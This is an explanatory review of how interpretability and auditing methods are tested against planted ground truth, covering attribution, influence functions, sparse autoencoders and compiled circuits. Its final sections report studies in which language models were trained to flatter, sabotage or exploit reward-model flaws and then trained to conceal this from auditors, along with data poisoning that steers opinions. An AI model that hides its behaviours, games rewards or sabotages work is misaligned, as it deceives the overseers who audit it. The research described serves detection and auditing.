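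Gradient scores 0.98 largely because the test measures importance in almost the same way. Each feature in the table has values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the team measures a feature's importance by lowering it by one step. The resulting change in output is almost the same as the gradient multiplied by 0.01. Integrated gradients measures the effect of the whole distance from zero, so it would score lower even if it made no mistakes. Interventions show the tester what the model uses, but the tester still has to choose how large a change to make, and that choice can decide which method scores highest.

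Another way to be sure that the planted cause is the real one is to build the network by hand, as *XAI-Units* does for tabular data. In one of its networks, some features add the same amount to the score of every class. They can't affect which class wins, so they should get no credit. The popular method DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on this test. The developers traced it to a normalisation step that the Captum library applied in the wrong place, and moving the step reduced the error to zero. On a natural network, users could not have told this programming error from a real property of the network.

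Hand-built networks can also be harder for attribution methods than trained ones. When one feature cancels another, DeepLIFT's average squared error was 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.061 on a trained one. In the hand-built network, the cancellation pushes the gradient to zero, so gradient-based methods give neither feature any credit. The developers think a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, some of which still have a gradient. This kind of failure may therefore be rarer in ordinary networks.

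The older experiments by Zhou's and Clark's teams used small networks, but the 2025 and 2026 tests support their main finding that no method is reliable across different kinds of data and planted cause. The rankings of the methods, however, vary between tests. SHAP was the best method on Zhou's birds, while its variant KernelSHAP was near the bottom on the trigger word and last on time series. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before any real analysis, developers train a model that is certain to use a known feature and check that their chosen method finds it. This advice is more useful than any general ranking because the results depend so much on the type of data.

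### Estimating the influence of a training example

Retraining a model without each example in turn would measure every example's influence directly, but it costs too much, so researchers use estimates. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, give the formula for a common one, the influence function:

influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, L(z) is the model's loss on it, and f is the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss on z depends on the model's parameters. The matrix H describes the curvature of the total training loss. Multiplying ∇L(z) by −H⁻¹ gives the direction and rate at which the parameters would change if z had slightly more weight in training, and ∇f converts this into a change in f. A positive influence predicts that more weight on z will increase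 f and less weight will reduce it.

A simple example is a model with a single parameter θ, trained to be close to 100 examples. If the loss is half the squared difference, θ ends up at the average of the examples, say 10. If one of the examples is 30, its influence on θ is 30 − 10 = 20. Deleting it removes 1/100 of the total weight, so the predicted change in θ is −20/100, or −0.20. The actual change after retraining on the other 99 examples is −0.202.

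Suppose that 20 of the examples are 30. Adding up the predicted effects of removing each one gives −4, but the remaining 80 examples average 5, so the real change is −5. The formula describes a tiny change in weight and becomes less accurate as the change grows. With a neural network, errors also arise because H is too large to calculate exactly and because training may stop before the loss reaches its minimum.

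### Planted training examples

A simple test is to mislabel some training examples on purpose, such as by marking 5% of the cat pictures as dogs, and check whether the method ranks those examples as the most harmful. The tester knows which labels are wrong but not how much each one affected the model. A wrong label among thousands of similar, correctly labelled pictures may do almost no harm. The method can also pass without estimating influence, because mislabelled examples often have an unusually high loss. The tester should therefore check whether sorting by loss alone does equally well.

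With a language model, the tester can insert an invented fact into the training data, such as the name of the mayor of a town that doesn't exist. After training, the tester asks for the mayor's name and checks whether the method traces the answer to the inserted text. Like the random labels in Zhou's experiment, the invented fact is meant to remove other ways of learning the answer, since no other text should contain it. But it also makes the test easy, because a search for the town's name would find the inserted text too. A better test would include decoys, such as texts that mention the town but not the mayor. It would also include paraphrases that give the mayor's name in different words.

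Planted examples can also imitate an attack. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) used their influence method to search training data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B for poisoned examples that steer the model's opinions. They report that the method detects these examples reliably, which is useful for cleaning data. Showing that it also measures influence would require removing the examples it ranks highest, retraining the model and checking that its opinions return to normal.

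### When other examples teach the same thing

Suppose a tester inserts ten copies of the sentence about the mayor, and six are enough for the model to learn the name. Removing one copy leaves nine, so the model still gives the right answer. Each copy therefore has zero influence by the retraining standard, although together they are the only cause. An influence method that scores every copy at zero would be correct by this standard but would fail a test of whether it can find the planted text.

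If the tester plants a fact that other training texts already contain, the model may produce it even without the planted example. A method that attributes the model's output to those other texts would then be right, but the tester would record an error.

Retraining can settle both cases before the tester scores any method. The tester trains the model with all the planted examples, with some of them and with none. If the behaviour remains with none, something else in the data is also causing it. If it disappears only when the whole group is removed, the group is the right unit to score. To give each copy a share of the credit, the tester can average the effect of adding that copy to random subsets of the group, as Shapley values do. In the mayor example, each of the ten copies would get a tenth of the credit.

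As with decompositions, the tester needs to control for dataset size, here with a run that leaves out an equal number of unrelated examples.

### Repeating the training with different random seeds

Two networks trained on the same data usually differ a little, because training starts from random values and uses the examples in random order. Panda and colleagues show that this order can affect influence estimates. They trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of two pictures of the digit 1. Common influence methods gave one of these pictures a high score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later.

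The scores may be right, since an early example could have a larger effect in that run. But someone who deletes examples based on one run can't expect the same effect in the next.

The tester therefore has to compare a group of runs that include the example with a group that don't. Suppose the test loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing an example raises the average by 0.02. The tester would need about 100 runs of each kind to detect this difference four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level. A few runs are enough when a planted behaviour is strong, such as when a model names the invented mayor in every run with the planted text and in none without it.

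Averaging an example's effect over training runs can still hide differences that matter. Panda and colleagues describe two harmful examples. Removing the first improves accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in every run, while removing the second improves it by 1 point, but only in one run out of ten. The average improvement is the same, but a developer who can train only once should remove the first, and one who trains many models and keeps the best should remove the second.

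They propose defining influence as how easily one can tell the results of the two groups of runs apart. In their main version, this is as hard as telling apart two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 whose centres are a distance μ apart. If μ is 0, the example makes no detectable difference. If μ is 3, guessing from a single result whether the example was in the training data would be wrong only about 7% of the time. Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs. Their method estimates it from a single run by comparing the gradients of training batches that contain the example with those of batches that don't. This takes far less computation, but the estimate still needs to be checked against retraining.

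### Do influence scores predict the effect of changing the data?

Luo and colleagues tested influence functions without planting anything. To find which fine-tuning examples affect a model's willingness to say that a question has no known answer, they scored the training examples for four open language models with one to seven billion parameters. For each model, they took the 2.5% of examples with the highest influence and the 2.5% with the lowest, and retrained after deleting them or doubling their weight. They did the same with random examples for comparison.

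The results did not reliably follow the predictions. Deleting examples that were predicted to encourage the behaviour, or doubling their weight, had small and unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights did not produce a consistent pattern either.

The team then kept the questions in the selected examples but rewrote the answers, so that they either declined to answer or gave an answer regardless. This had large effects in the expected directions, and larger ones than rewriting random examples. They repeated the whole experiment with a seven-billion-parameter model and its refusal of harmful requests. On HarmBench, a collection of such requests, the unmodified model scored 0.841, where a higher score is safer:

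| Change to the selected examples | Predicted to increase refusals | Predicted to reduce refusals | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

In the first row, the examples that should have made the model safer made it slightly less safe, and the supposedly harmful ones made it slightly safer. The scores still contain information, since in the last row rewriting the examples with the highest influence did far more damage than rewriting random ones. On another set of harmful prompts, however, rewriting random examples to discourage refusal did almost as much damage (0.346, against 0.334 for the examples with the highest influence).

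The size of the groups is unlikely to explain the failure. In the model that learns an average, deleting 2.5% of the data makes the prediction wrong by only about 2.5%. Redundancy is a more plausible cause, because a large fine-tuning dataset may contain many other examples that encourage refusal and would make up for the deleted ones. Rewriting avoids this problem by adding a new signal instead of removing one of many. The approximation of H could also be at fault, as could the choice of f, which was the probability of certain answers rather than the refusal rate. The experiment doesn't separate these possible causes.

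Luo's team used the same order of training data in every run, so the order can't have caused the differences between runs. But Panda's experiment suggests that a different order could produce a different list of influential examples.

The influence scores in this experiment identified examples related to the behaviour but failed to predict the effect of removing them. A planted test that only checks whether a method finds the inserted examples would have missed this failure. To detect it, the tester also has to delete the method's highest-ranked examples, retrain the model several times, and compare the change with both the prediction and the effect of deleting random examples.

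## Recovering planted features and circuits inside a network

Attributing a network's output to inputs and training examples does not show what happens inside the network. To study that, researchers try to identify features, the concepts that a network's activations represent, and circuits, the parts of the network that compute with those features. To plant a known answer, testers can build artificial activations from known features, or they can write or train a known circuit into a network's weights.

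### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model processes a word, each layer produces an activation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. If the directions overlap slightly, a network can represent more features than its activations have dimensions, which is called superposition.

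Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find these directions. Leaving aside the notation, the equations in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, are:

f = σ(E(a − b) + c)
â = Df + b

The encoder E turns the activation a into a much longer list f, whose entries are called latents. The function σ sets most of them to zero, and a latent that is not zero is said to fire. The decoder D then multiplies each latent by its own direction and adds up the results to get the reconstruction â. So the decoder's columns correspond to the profiles in the mixture equation, and f corresponds to the shares. Training minimises

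‖a − â‖² + λS + αU

where S penalises lists with too many active latents and U, which only some designs use, revives latents that never fire. The SAE designs differ mainly in how they keep f sparse:

- The standard design penalises the sum of the latents' strengths.
- BatchTopK keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of inputs.
- JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold that it has to exceed.
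- Matryoshka SAEs must also reconstruct the activation from only the first few latents, which pushes general concepts to the front of the list.
- Matching Pursuit picks latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best fits what the earlier ones left unexplained.

An SAE recovers a feature if one of its latents has the right direction and fires on the right inputs. Training for sparsity can prevent both. Suppose a network has one feature for "dog" and another for "golden retriever", with perpendicular directions and equal strengths. A picture of a golden retriever activates both. The SAE can reconstruct it with one latent instead of two by learning a latent for the sum of the two directions and using the "dog" latent only for other breeds. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the combined latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the true "golden retriever" direction,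 where 1 would be a perfect match. If a fifth of the dogs are golden retrievers, the "dog" latent also misses a fifth of all dogs. Researchers call this feature absorption, and it would not show up in the reconstruction error.

### A dictionary with 16,384 known directions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's standard test, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 planted directions in a space of 768 dimensions. No language model is involved. A program generates each activation in four steps:

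1. It draws a random number for every feature and activates the feature if the number exceeds a threshold. The numbers are slightly correlated, so some features tend to occur together.
2. It switches off any feature whose parent is inactive. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees, in which each parent has four children and at most one of them can be active at a time.
3. It draws a strength for each active feature. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's.
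4. It multiplies the directions by these strengths and adds them up, together with a constant offset.

The firing rates are skewed, as word frequencies are in natural language. The specified rates run from 40% of samples for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest. An average activation contains 34 features. A typical direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

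The SAEs deliberately have only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because real language models probably contain more features than any SAE has latents. Each SAE trains on 200 million activations, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

One of the two recovery scores, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), measures how well an SAE recovers the directions of the planted features. An algorithm pairs each latent with a different planted feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the pairs' absolute cosine similarities. Even a random direction has a similarity of about 0.15 with the nearest of the 16,384 features, so a useless SAE would score well above zero.

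The second score, F1, treats each latent as a detector for the feature it most resembles. Precision is the share of its firings in which the feature is really present, recall is the share of the feature's appearances that it catches, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The "dog" latent above has a precision of 100%, a recall of 80% and an F1 of 0.89. Simple accuracy would be high even for a latent that never fires, because most features are rare.

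### Which designs failed, and how

These data suit SAEs unusually well because every feature is a direction, but none of the five designs recovered the features cleanly. The Matryoshka design had the best F1, about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The comparison is not quite fair, since only the classifiers were trained with labels and each SAE latent counts only for the feature it most resembles. But it does show that a linear method could extract the information.

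The Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but did poorly on both MCC and F1. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions, originally 768, from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the directions overlap more. The other designs then reconstructed less of the variation, while Matching Pursuit reconstructed more but scored lower on MCC and F1. Choosing latents one after another apparently lets it use accidental overlaps between directions to improve the fit. This is another case of a good fit with the wrong parts, which the testers could detect because they knew the right ones.

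Matryoshka SAEs showed the opposite pattern, with the best feature recovery but poor reconstruction. They did worse when only a few latents could fire at once, because many latents then almost never fired. In every design, letting more latents fire raised recall but lowered precision, so users have to trade missed features against false alarms.

Changing the planted data exposed further weaknesses. Stronger correlations between features improved reconstruction but slightly reduced F1, which fits earlier evidence that SAEs combine features that occur together into one latent. When feature strengths varied widely, MCC rose and F1 fell for every design, since a weakly active feature is hard to distinguish from the overlap of others. The standard design had the best MCC in that setting, although it did badly in the main test.

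Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAE designs and their training are the bottleneck, not the linear representation hypothesis. This result weakens a common explanation for the failures of SAEs on language models, which is that the features may not be linear directions. It doesn't establish which part of the training causes the problem. An SAE with 4,096 latents has to reconstruct activations that contain features from a dictionary of 16,384, and minimising the squared error rewards it for blending them. Clean recovery may therefore be impossible at this width with this objective. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this but regard it as the problem to solve, because the same limitation applies to SAEs for real models. Training some SAEs with 16,384 latents would show how much of the error comes from the width.

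### Auditing the scores used on real models

Developers rank SAEs for real language models with a collection of indirect scores called SAEBench. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin checked some of these scores against the synthetic dictionary. He could adapt three of them:

- Sparse probing picks the few latents most informative about a concept and measures how accurately a classifier can detect the concept from those latents alone.
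- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example where all the doctors are men. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a classifier for each of four related classes, such as professions. It removes the latents that matter most to one classifier and measures how much more that classifier suffers than the other three.

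Two other scores need natural language, so Chanin could not test them this way. In automated interpretation, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict when the latent fires. RAVEL measures whether removing latents changes one fact a model gives about, say, a city, without changing others.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. He added three degraded controls, two with random weights and one with its decoder's directions shuffled. He also built an oracle, which has the true directions of the first 4,096 features and always fires correctly. The next table gives rank correlations between each score and the true quality of the 35 trained SAEs. +1 means the score ranks the SAEs in the correct order, and −1 means it ranks them in reverse order.

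| Score | Latents used or removed | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combined features | 16 | +0.82 | +0.46 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |

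With 500 latents removed, SCR tends to give better SAEs lower scores. One possible reason is that a good SAE keeps the unwanted attribute in a few latents, so removing hundreds more destroys useful information, but the audit doesn't test this. At the usual setting of ten latents, the correlation between SCR score and SAE quality looks reasonable, but SCR ranked the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, an error that would have gone unnoticed without the oracle.

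TPP is uncorrelated with MCC at its usual setting of ten latents, and negatively correlated with F1 at all three settings in the audit's main results. As a negative control, Chanin also ran TPP on rare features that the SAEs were too small to track, where a sound score should have found little. TPP's correlation with MCC was higher on these features.

Sparse probing did best, although Chanin used a lenient standard, counting a score as successful if it tracked either MCC or F1. Sparse probing also stops distinguishing between good SAEs. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, while their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

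These correlations are less precise than 35 SAEs might suggest, because the SAEs come from only five designs, and those of the same design tend to resemble each other. Chanin repeated the test on three variants of the synthetic data with other dictionaries, but this evidence is weaker still because each variant had only five trained SAEs. The correlations of SCR with MCC were +0.90, +0.30 and −0.10, and he takes this as a sign that SCR is fragile. With five SAEs, however, chance alone produces a correlation at least as strong as 0.90, positive or negative, about 8% of the time.

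Chanin also applied two of the controls to an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, where all the scores could run:

| Score | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The SAE with the shuffled decoder scores the same as the intact one on sparse probing and automated interpretation, because neither metric uses the decoder, so neither can show that its directions are wrong. Scores for random weights are also surprisingly high on both metrics, and someone who saw only 0.744 might think the SAE had learned something. SCR drops to zero on both controls, so it can be used to identify a ruined SAE, although it isn't reliable for ranking working ones. TPP drops too, but its score for the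 trained SAE varied so much between runs (standard deviation 0.029) that the gap is less reliable.

Finally, Chanin followed four SAEs through their training on Gemma-2-2B. With 500 latents removed, both SCR and TPP declined during training, and at its usual setting SCR declined for two of the four SAEs. This test needs no planted answer, but it assumes that training doesn't make an SAE worse. That may not hold, since the Matching Pursuit results show that an SAE can learn to reconstruct better while its features get worse. But here the other main scores improved during training, and SCR and TPP had already failed against the planted dictionary, so Chanin's advice to stop using them to compare SAEs seems sound.

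### What synthetic activations leave out

As in the air pollution simulations, the generator shares the method's central assumption, in this case that features are linear directions. Real networks may represent some concepts differently. For example, the days of the week could lie on a circle, so that no single direction would represent the day. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also point out that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how deep their hierarchies go, so the generator's settings are guesses. Real networks may also have complications that nobody has thought of.

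They defend their synthetic data by noting that it reproduces several patterns seen in real models. Supervised classifiers beat SAEs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well, and Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs have the same contrasting strengths. This makes it less likely that the failures are peculiar to the synthetic data. The last pattern is weaker support than the others because the evidence for it in real models comes from SAEBench, and some SAEBench scores then failed the audit.

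Synthetic activations are also limited because no later layers process them. In a language model, later layers turn activations into words, and researchers often want to change a feature to change what the model writes. Testing such changes requires a real model and another source of known answers.

### Supervised dictionaries for one task

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) was an early attempt. It used GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and a sentence-completion task that researchers had already studied closely. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". The paper described each sentence by three attributes: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two appears first.

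Makelov and colleagues calculated a direction for each value of each attribute. The direction for "Mary" as the answer is the average activation over sentences where the answer is Mary, minus the average over all sentences. An activation is then roughly the overall average plus three such directions. To change the answer from Mary to Mike, they subtracted the Mary direction and added the Mike direction. They checked these edits against a known result, the activation that the model produces when Mike is in the sentence.

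Edits using the supervised directions worked well, so they could serve as a benchmark for SAEs, which find directions without labels. Standard SAEs trained on sentences of this type preserved the information the model needed but were much worse for editing it. Standard SAEs trained on general text did worse at both. Newer designs, especially TopK, which lets a fixed number of latents fire, came close to the supervised directions when the testers could choose the latents that suited each edit.

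An edit can produce the right answer even if the SAE has not separated the attributes. With about 100,000 latents, an SAE could have a separate latent for every combination of two names and their order, and represent each sentence with one latent. Swapping that latent would produce the right answer by replacing both names and their order at once. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the activation each edit removed.

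The supervised directions are a strong reference but not a planted answer, because the testers chose the attributes and the network could divide the same information differently. Makelov and colleagues therefore compared what one can do with the two sets of directions and didn't require them to match. Their method also takes a lot of work for each new task, and the sentences all follow the same few templates.

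### Known concepts that vary together

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, planted concepts in text instead of activations. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 sentences, each labelled for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They could control how often two concepts coincided, for example by including more sentences that were both positive and about science. They then trained SAEs on the activations these sentences produced in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M, a much smaller model.

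The SAEs did well by the usual measures. Most latents responded to only one concept, and simple classifiers could identify all the concepts from the latents. The main flaw was that the SAEs spread each concept over several latents, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy. Classifiers trained directly on the activations identified the concepts better than any SAE until the correlation between two concepts reached 0.9. Mueller's team therefore recommends supervised methods when the concepts of interest are known in advance.

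If a latent responds only to tense, one might expect that changing it would affect only tense. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering. They took the latent most correlated with each concept, set it to five times its highest normal value, and measured how a classifier at the model's last layer changed its estimates of all the concepts. Their score for selectivity is

selectivity = change in the intended concept / total change in the other concepts

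ignoring the signs of the changes. These are the averages when the planted correlation was 0.1:

| SAE design | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, the standard design | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| SSAE, trained on differences between pairs of sentences | 0.29 | 0.37 |

At a score of 0.25, the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. This total covers between seven and nine values of the other concepts, so each unintended change is on average about half the size of the intended one, which is still far from independent control. Some concepts did much better than the average, with scores above 1.

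Mueller's team then steered two latents at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so the latents didn't interfere with each other, but each one influenced several concepts on its own. Evidence that two features occupy separate parts of the activation space therefore doesn't guarantee that a user can change one concept without changing the other.

The side effects have several possible explanations. Setting a latent to five times its maximum takes the model well outside its normal range. The latent that best detects a concept in the input may not be the one that controls it in the output, although Mueller's team also tried a selection method that takes the output into account. Some side effects may also come from connections the model has learned between concepts. If a model has learned that scientific writing is rarely emotional, changing a perfectly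 isolated "science" feature would still shift its estimate of sentiment in later layers. The planted labels can show which concepts a sentence contains, but not how the model connects them.

### Networks with nothing to find

A network that has learned nothing is a natural blank for an SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on networks with the architecture of ordinary language models but random weights. The latents from these SAEs scored about as highly on automated interpretation as those from SAEs for trained models.

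A random network still produces different activations for different words, so an SAE can learn a latent that fires on the word "river", and a language model can correctly describe the text that activates it. But that description isn't evidence that the network learned anything about rivers.

Results from random controls can depend on what is random. Chanin's control, an SAE with random weights on a trained network, scored 0.694 for automated interpretation, compared with 0.790 for the trained SAE. His audit also cites a 2026 paper by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs based on random features matched trained ones on three kinds of test, including sparse probing. A tester should therefore say exactly what was random and include more than one such control.

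### Injecting a concept to test self-reports

A language model's description of its own internal state is also a kind of attribution, and testers can check it by planting the state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) recorded a model's activations while it processed a prompt about a given word and subtracted the average activations for other words. He added the resulting direction to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

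At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. It almost never reported an injected thought in control trials, where Lindsey injected nothing. Weak injections went unnoticed and strong ones made the answers incoherent, so the method works only within a narrow range of strengths.

Adding a direction for "ocean" makes a model more likely to say "ocean" whether or not it has noticed anything, so naming the concept is weaker evidence than the model saying it had noticed a thought before it named one. This stronger evidence covers only states that an experimenter has forced on the model, which may differ from those that arise when it works normally. Newer models have since replaced Claude Opus 4.1, so the 20% describes one model in 2025 and is not a current estimate.

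### Circuits written into the weights

The most direct way to plant a known circuit is to construct the network's weights instead of training them. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built a compiler, *Tracr*, for this purpose. The user writes a short program, for example one that calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The compiler gives each variable its own directions in the activations and works out weights that carry out each step, so the user knows what every part of the network does.

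Compiled networks differ from trained ones in that most of their weights are zero, each part has one function, and the variables don't overlap. A method that reported every part with nonzero weights might find the whole circuit in a compiled network, but it would be useless on a language model, where almost all the weights are nonzero.

*InterpBench*, the 2024 collection of networks that came up in the LessWrong discussion, was a response to this problem. It starts with a known circuit, often from Tracr, and trains an ordinary network to follow it. Suppose the program counts the x's in a text and answers "yes" if there are more than two, and one part of the network is assigned the count. Running the program on a text with one x, but inserting the count from a text with four, changes the answer from "no" to "yes". *InterpBench* makes the same swap in the assigned part of the network and trains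 the network until its answer changes too. The training also swaps the parts outside the circuit and teaches the network to give the same answer despite these swaps.

The resulting network has realistic weights and a known circuit. Testers can use a circuit-finding method to score every connection, then check whether the planted connections score highest. InterpBench compared several methods and found that ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and measures the effect, did better than the basic form of attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from gradients and is much faster.

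These rankings are now mainly of historical interest. *MIB*, a larger benchmark from 2025, includes a network from InterpBench but mostly uses ordinary language models. Attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to keep did best in its circuit tests. Ordinary models have no planted circuit to compare against, so for them the benchmark measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. The ranking may have changed because of the newer methods, the different networks or the different score.

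### Is the planted circuit the only correct answer?

A circuit-finding method can return something other than the planted circuit without being wrong. Suppose a network has two separate paths that both detect the letter x, and either is enough to produce the answer. A method that looks for the smallest sufficient circuit will return only one path, because that path alone reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly. Scored against the planted answer, it has missed half the circuit. A method that removes one connection at a time will find neither path, because whenever it breaks one, the other still produces the answer.

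Such redundancy occurs in trained models. The circuit that earlier researchers found in GPT-2 Small for the task with Mary and John includes backup parts that take over when others are disabled. A planted circuit without backups is therefore easier to find than many natural ones.

InterpBench's training makes this less of a problem because it penalises any influence from outside the circuit. If the training succeeds, no second circuit elsewhere in the network can be producing the answer. But the training doesn't determine how each part works inside. The part assigned to the count might really count the x's, or it might store only whether there are more than two. Both would pass the same swaps, because the answer depends only on whether there are more than two. To decide between them, the tester would need a program with a second output that depends on the exact number.

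Testers can compare a returned circuit's connections with the planted ones and test whether the circuit can produce the right answers on its own. A circuit that fails both tests is wrong. One that matches few of the planted connections but passes the second test may be a valid alternative, so the tester should look for redundancy in the network before counting it as an error.

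## Finding behaviours planted in language models

People who audit a language model before its release usually care more about what it does than how its circuits work. They want to know, for example, whether it flatters users or quietly favours one country in policy discussions. To test auditing tools, researchers train such a behaviour into a model and ask an investigator, either a person or another language model, to find out what it is. A tool's uplift is how much it improves the investigator's success, measured by comparing investigations with and without the tool.

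### Training a behaviour into a model

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta. One behaviour was to agree with users even when they are wrong. Another was to give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. The team planted each behaviour in two ways:

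- Transcripts: the model trains on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, plus 3,000 ordinary conversations so that it stays normal the rest of the time.
- Documents: the model trains on 40,000 invented texts in which evaluators report the behaviour in a fictional model called PRISM-4. It sees descriptions of the behaviour instead of demonstrations, but when told that it is PRISM-4, it behaves as described.

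When Sheshadri and colleagues questioned these models, those trained on transcripts admitted the behaviour on about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents on 51%. A real model with a hidden behaviour might not disclose it so readily, so the team trained the models not to confess. To get training examples, they told a separate language model to play a PRISM-4 that had the behaviour, had another model interrogate it, and rewrote any answer that revealed the behaviour. The milder version of this training uses only the rewritten answers. The stronger version also trains the model to avoid the original confessions, and it reduced confessions to 1–2% in the models trained on transcripts. The team made 56 models in total, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two levels of concealment.

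The team then measured how strongly each model showed its planted behaviour, using 50 scenarios designed to bring it out. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. Without this check, a tester might blame an investigator for failing to find a behaviour the model doesn't have.

Training can also plant unintended behaviours. The AuditBench team later noticed that some models went on to write the user's next message after finishing their own. This happened because about 11% of the training pairs for the stronger concealment training mistakenly had a user's message as the preferred answer. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. The success rates below come from the repeated experiments.

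### The investigator and its tools

The AuditBench investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can chat freely with the target model and usually gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it names ten behaviours that the target might have. Another language model checks whether any of the ten is correct. The team ran the agent 16 times on each target with each tool, so each tool's overall success rate is based on 896 runs.

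This score does not penalise the agent for nine wrong guesses, so it measures detection but not false alarms. Testers can count false alarms by including models with no planted behaviour, as Anthropic did in a blind test with five models. Three had learned to sabotage their users' work and two were ordinary. A human auditor working with an automated agent had to predict which were which.

Black-box tools change how the investigator questions the model. With prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer. With user sampling, the model has to write the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, it continues a piece of text outside any conversation. White-box tools use the model's activations. They include sparse autoencoders and four others:

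- The logit lens takes activations from a middle layer and applies the model's last step, which turns activations into word predictions.
- An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in plain language.
- Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model writes, such as the difference between its activations for an honest and a dishonest answer.
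- A natural-language autoencoder has one model describe an activation in words and another reconstruct the activation from the description.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested all of these except natural-language autoencoders.

### The 2025 auditing game

Human teams played an earlier version of this game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which imitate human ratings to score a language model's answers during training. They first trained the model on invented documents describing some 50 such flaws, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They then trained it to act on most of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so.

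The designers kept five flaws out of this further training. If the model exploits these too, it has probably learned to do whatever it believes reward models score highly; if not, it may have learned only a list of habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and found that their model exploited the held-back flaws too. An investigator who reports only that the model favours chocolate has therefore found one effect of the planted objective but not the objective itself.

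Three of the four human teams found the objective. This shows that an audit can succeed, but four teams are too few to measure how much a particular tool helped. The teams also differ in skill, and no team can repeat the audit once it knows the answer.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent play the same game using chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data. It found the objective in 13% of attempts. It often fixed on an early guess, so the team ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. They report that the interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to winning.

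The game may overstate how useful searching the training data would be in practice, because the data include documents describing the flaws. A company auditing its own model could search the data too, but a goal that arose by accident would probably have no documents explaining it. Bricken's team also developed the agent on this game, so its success rate may be lower on other models.

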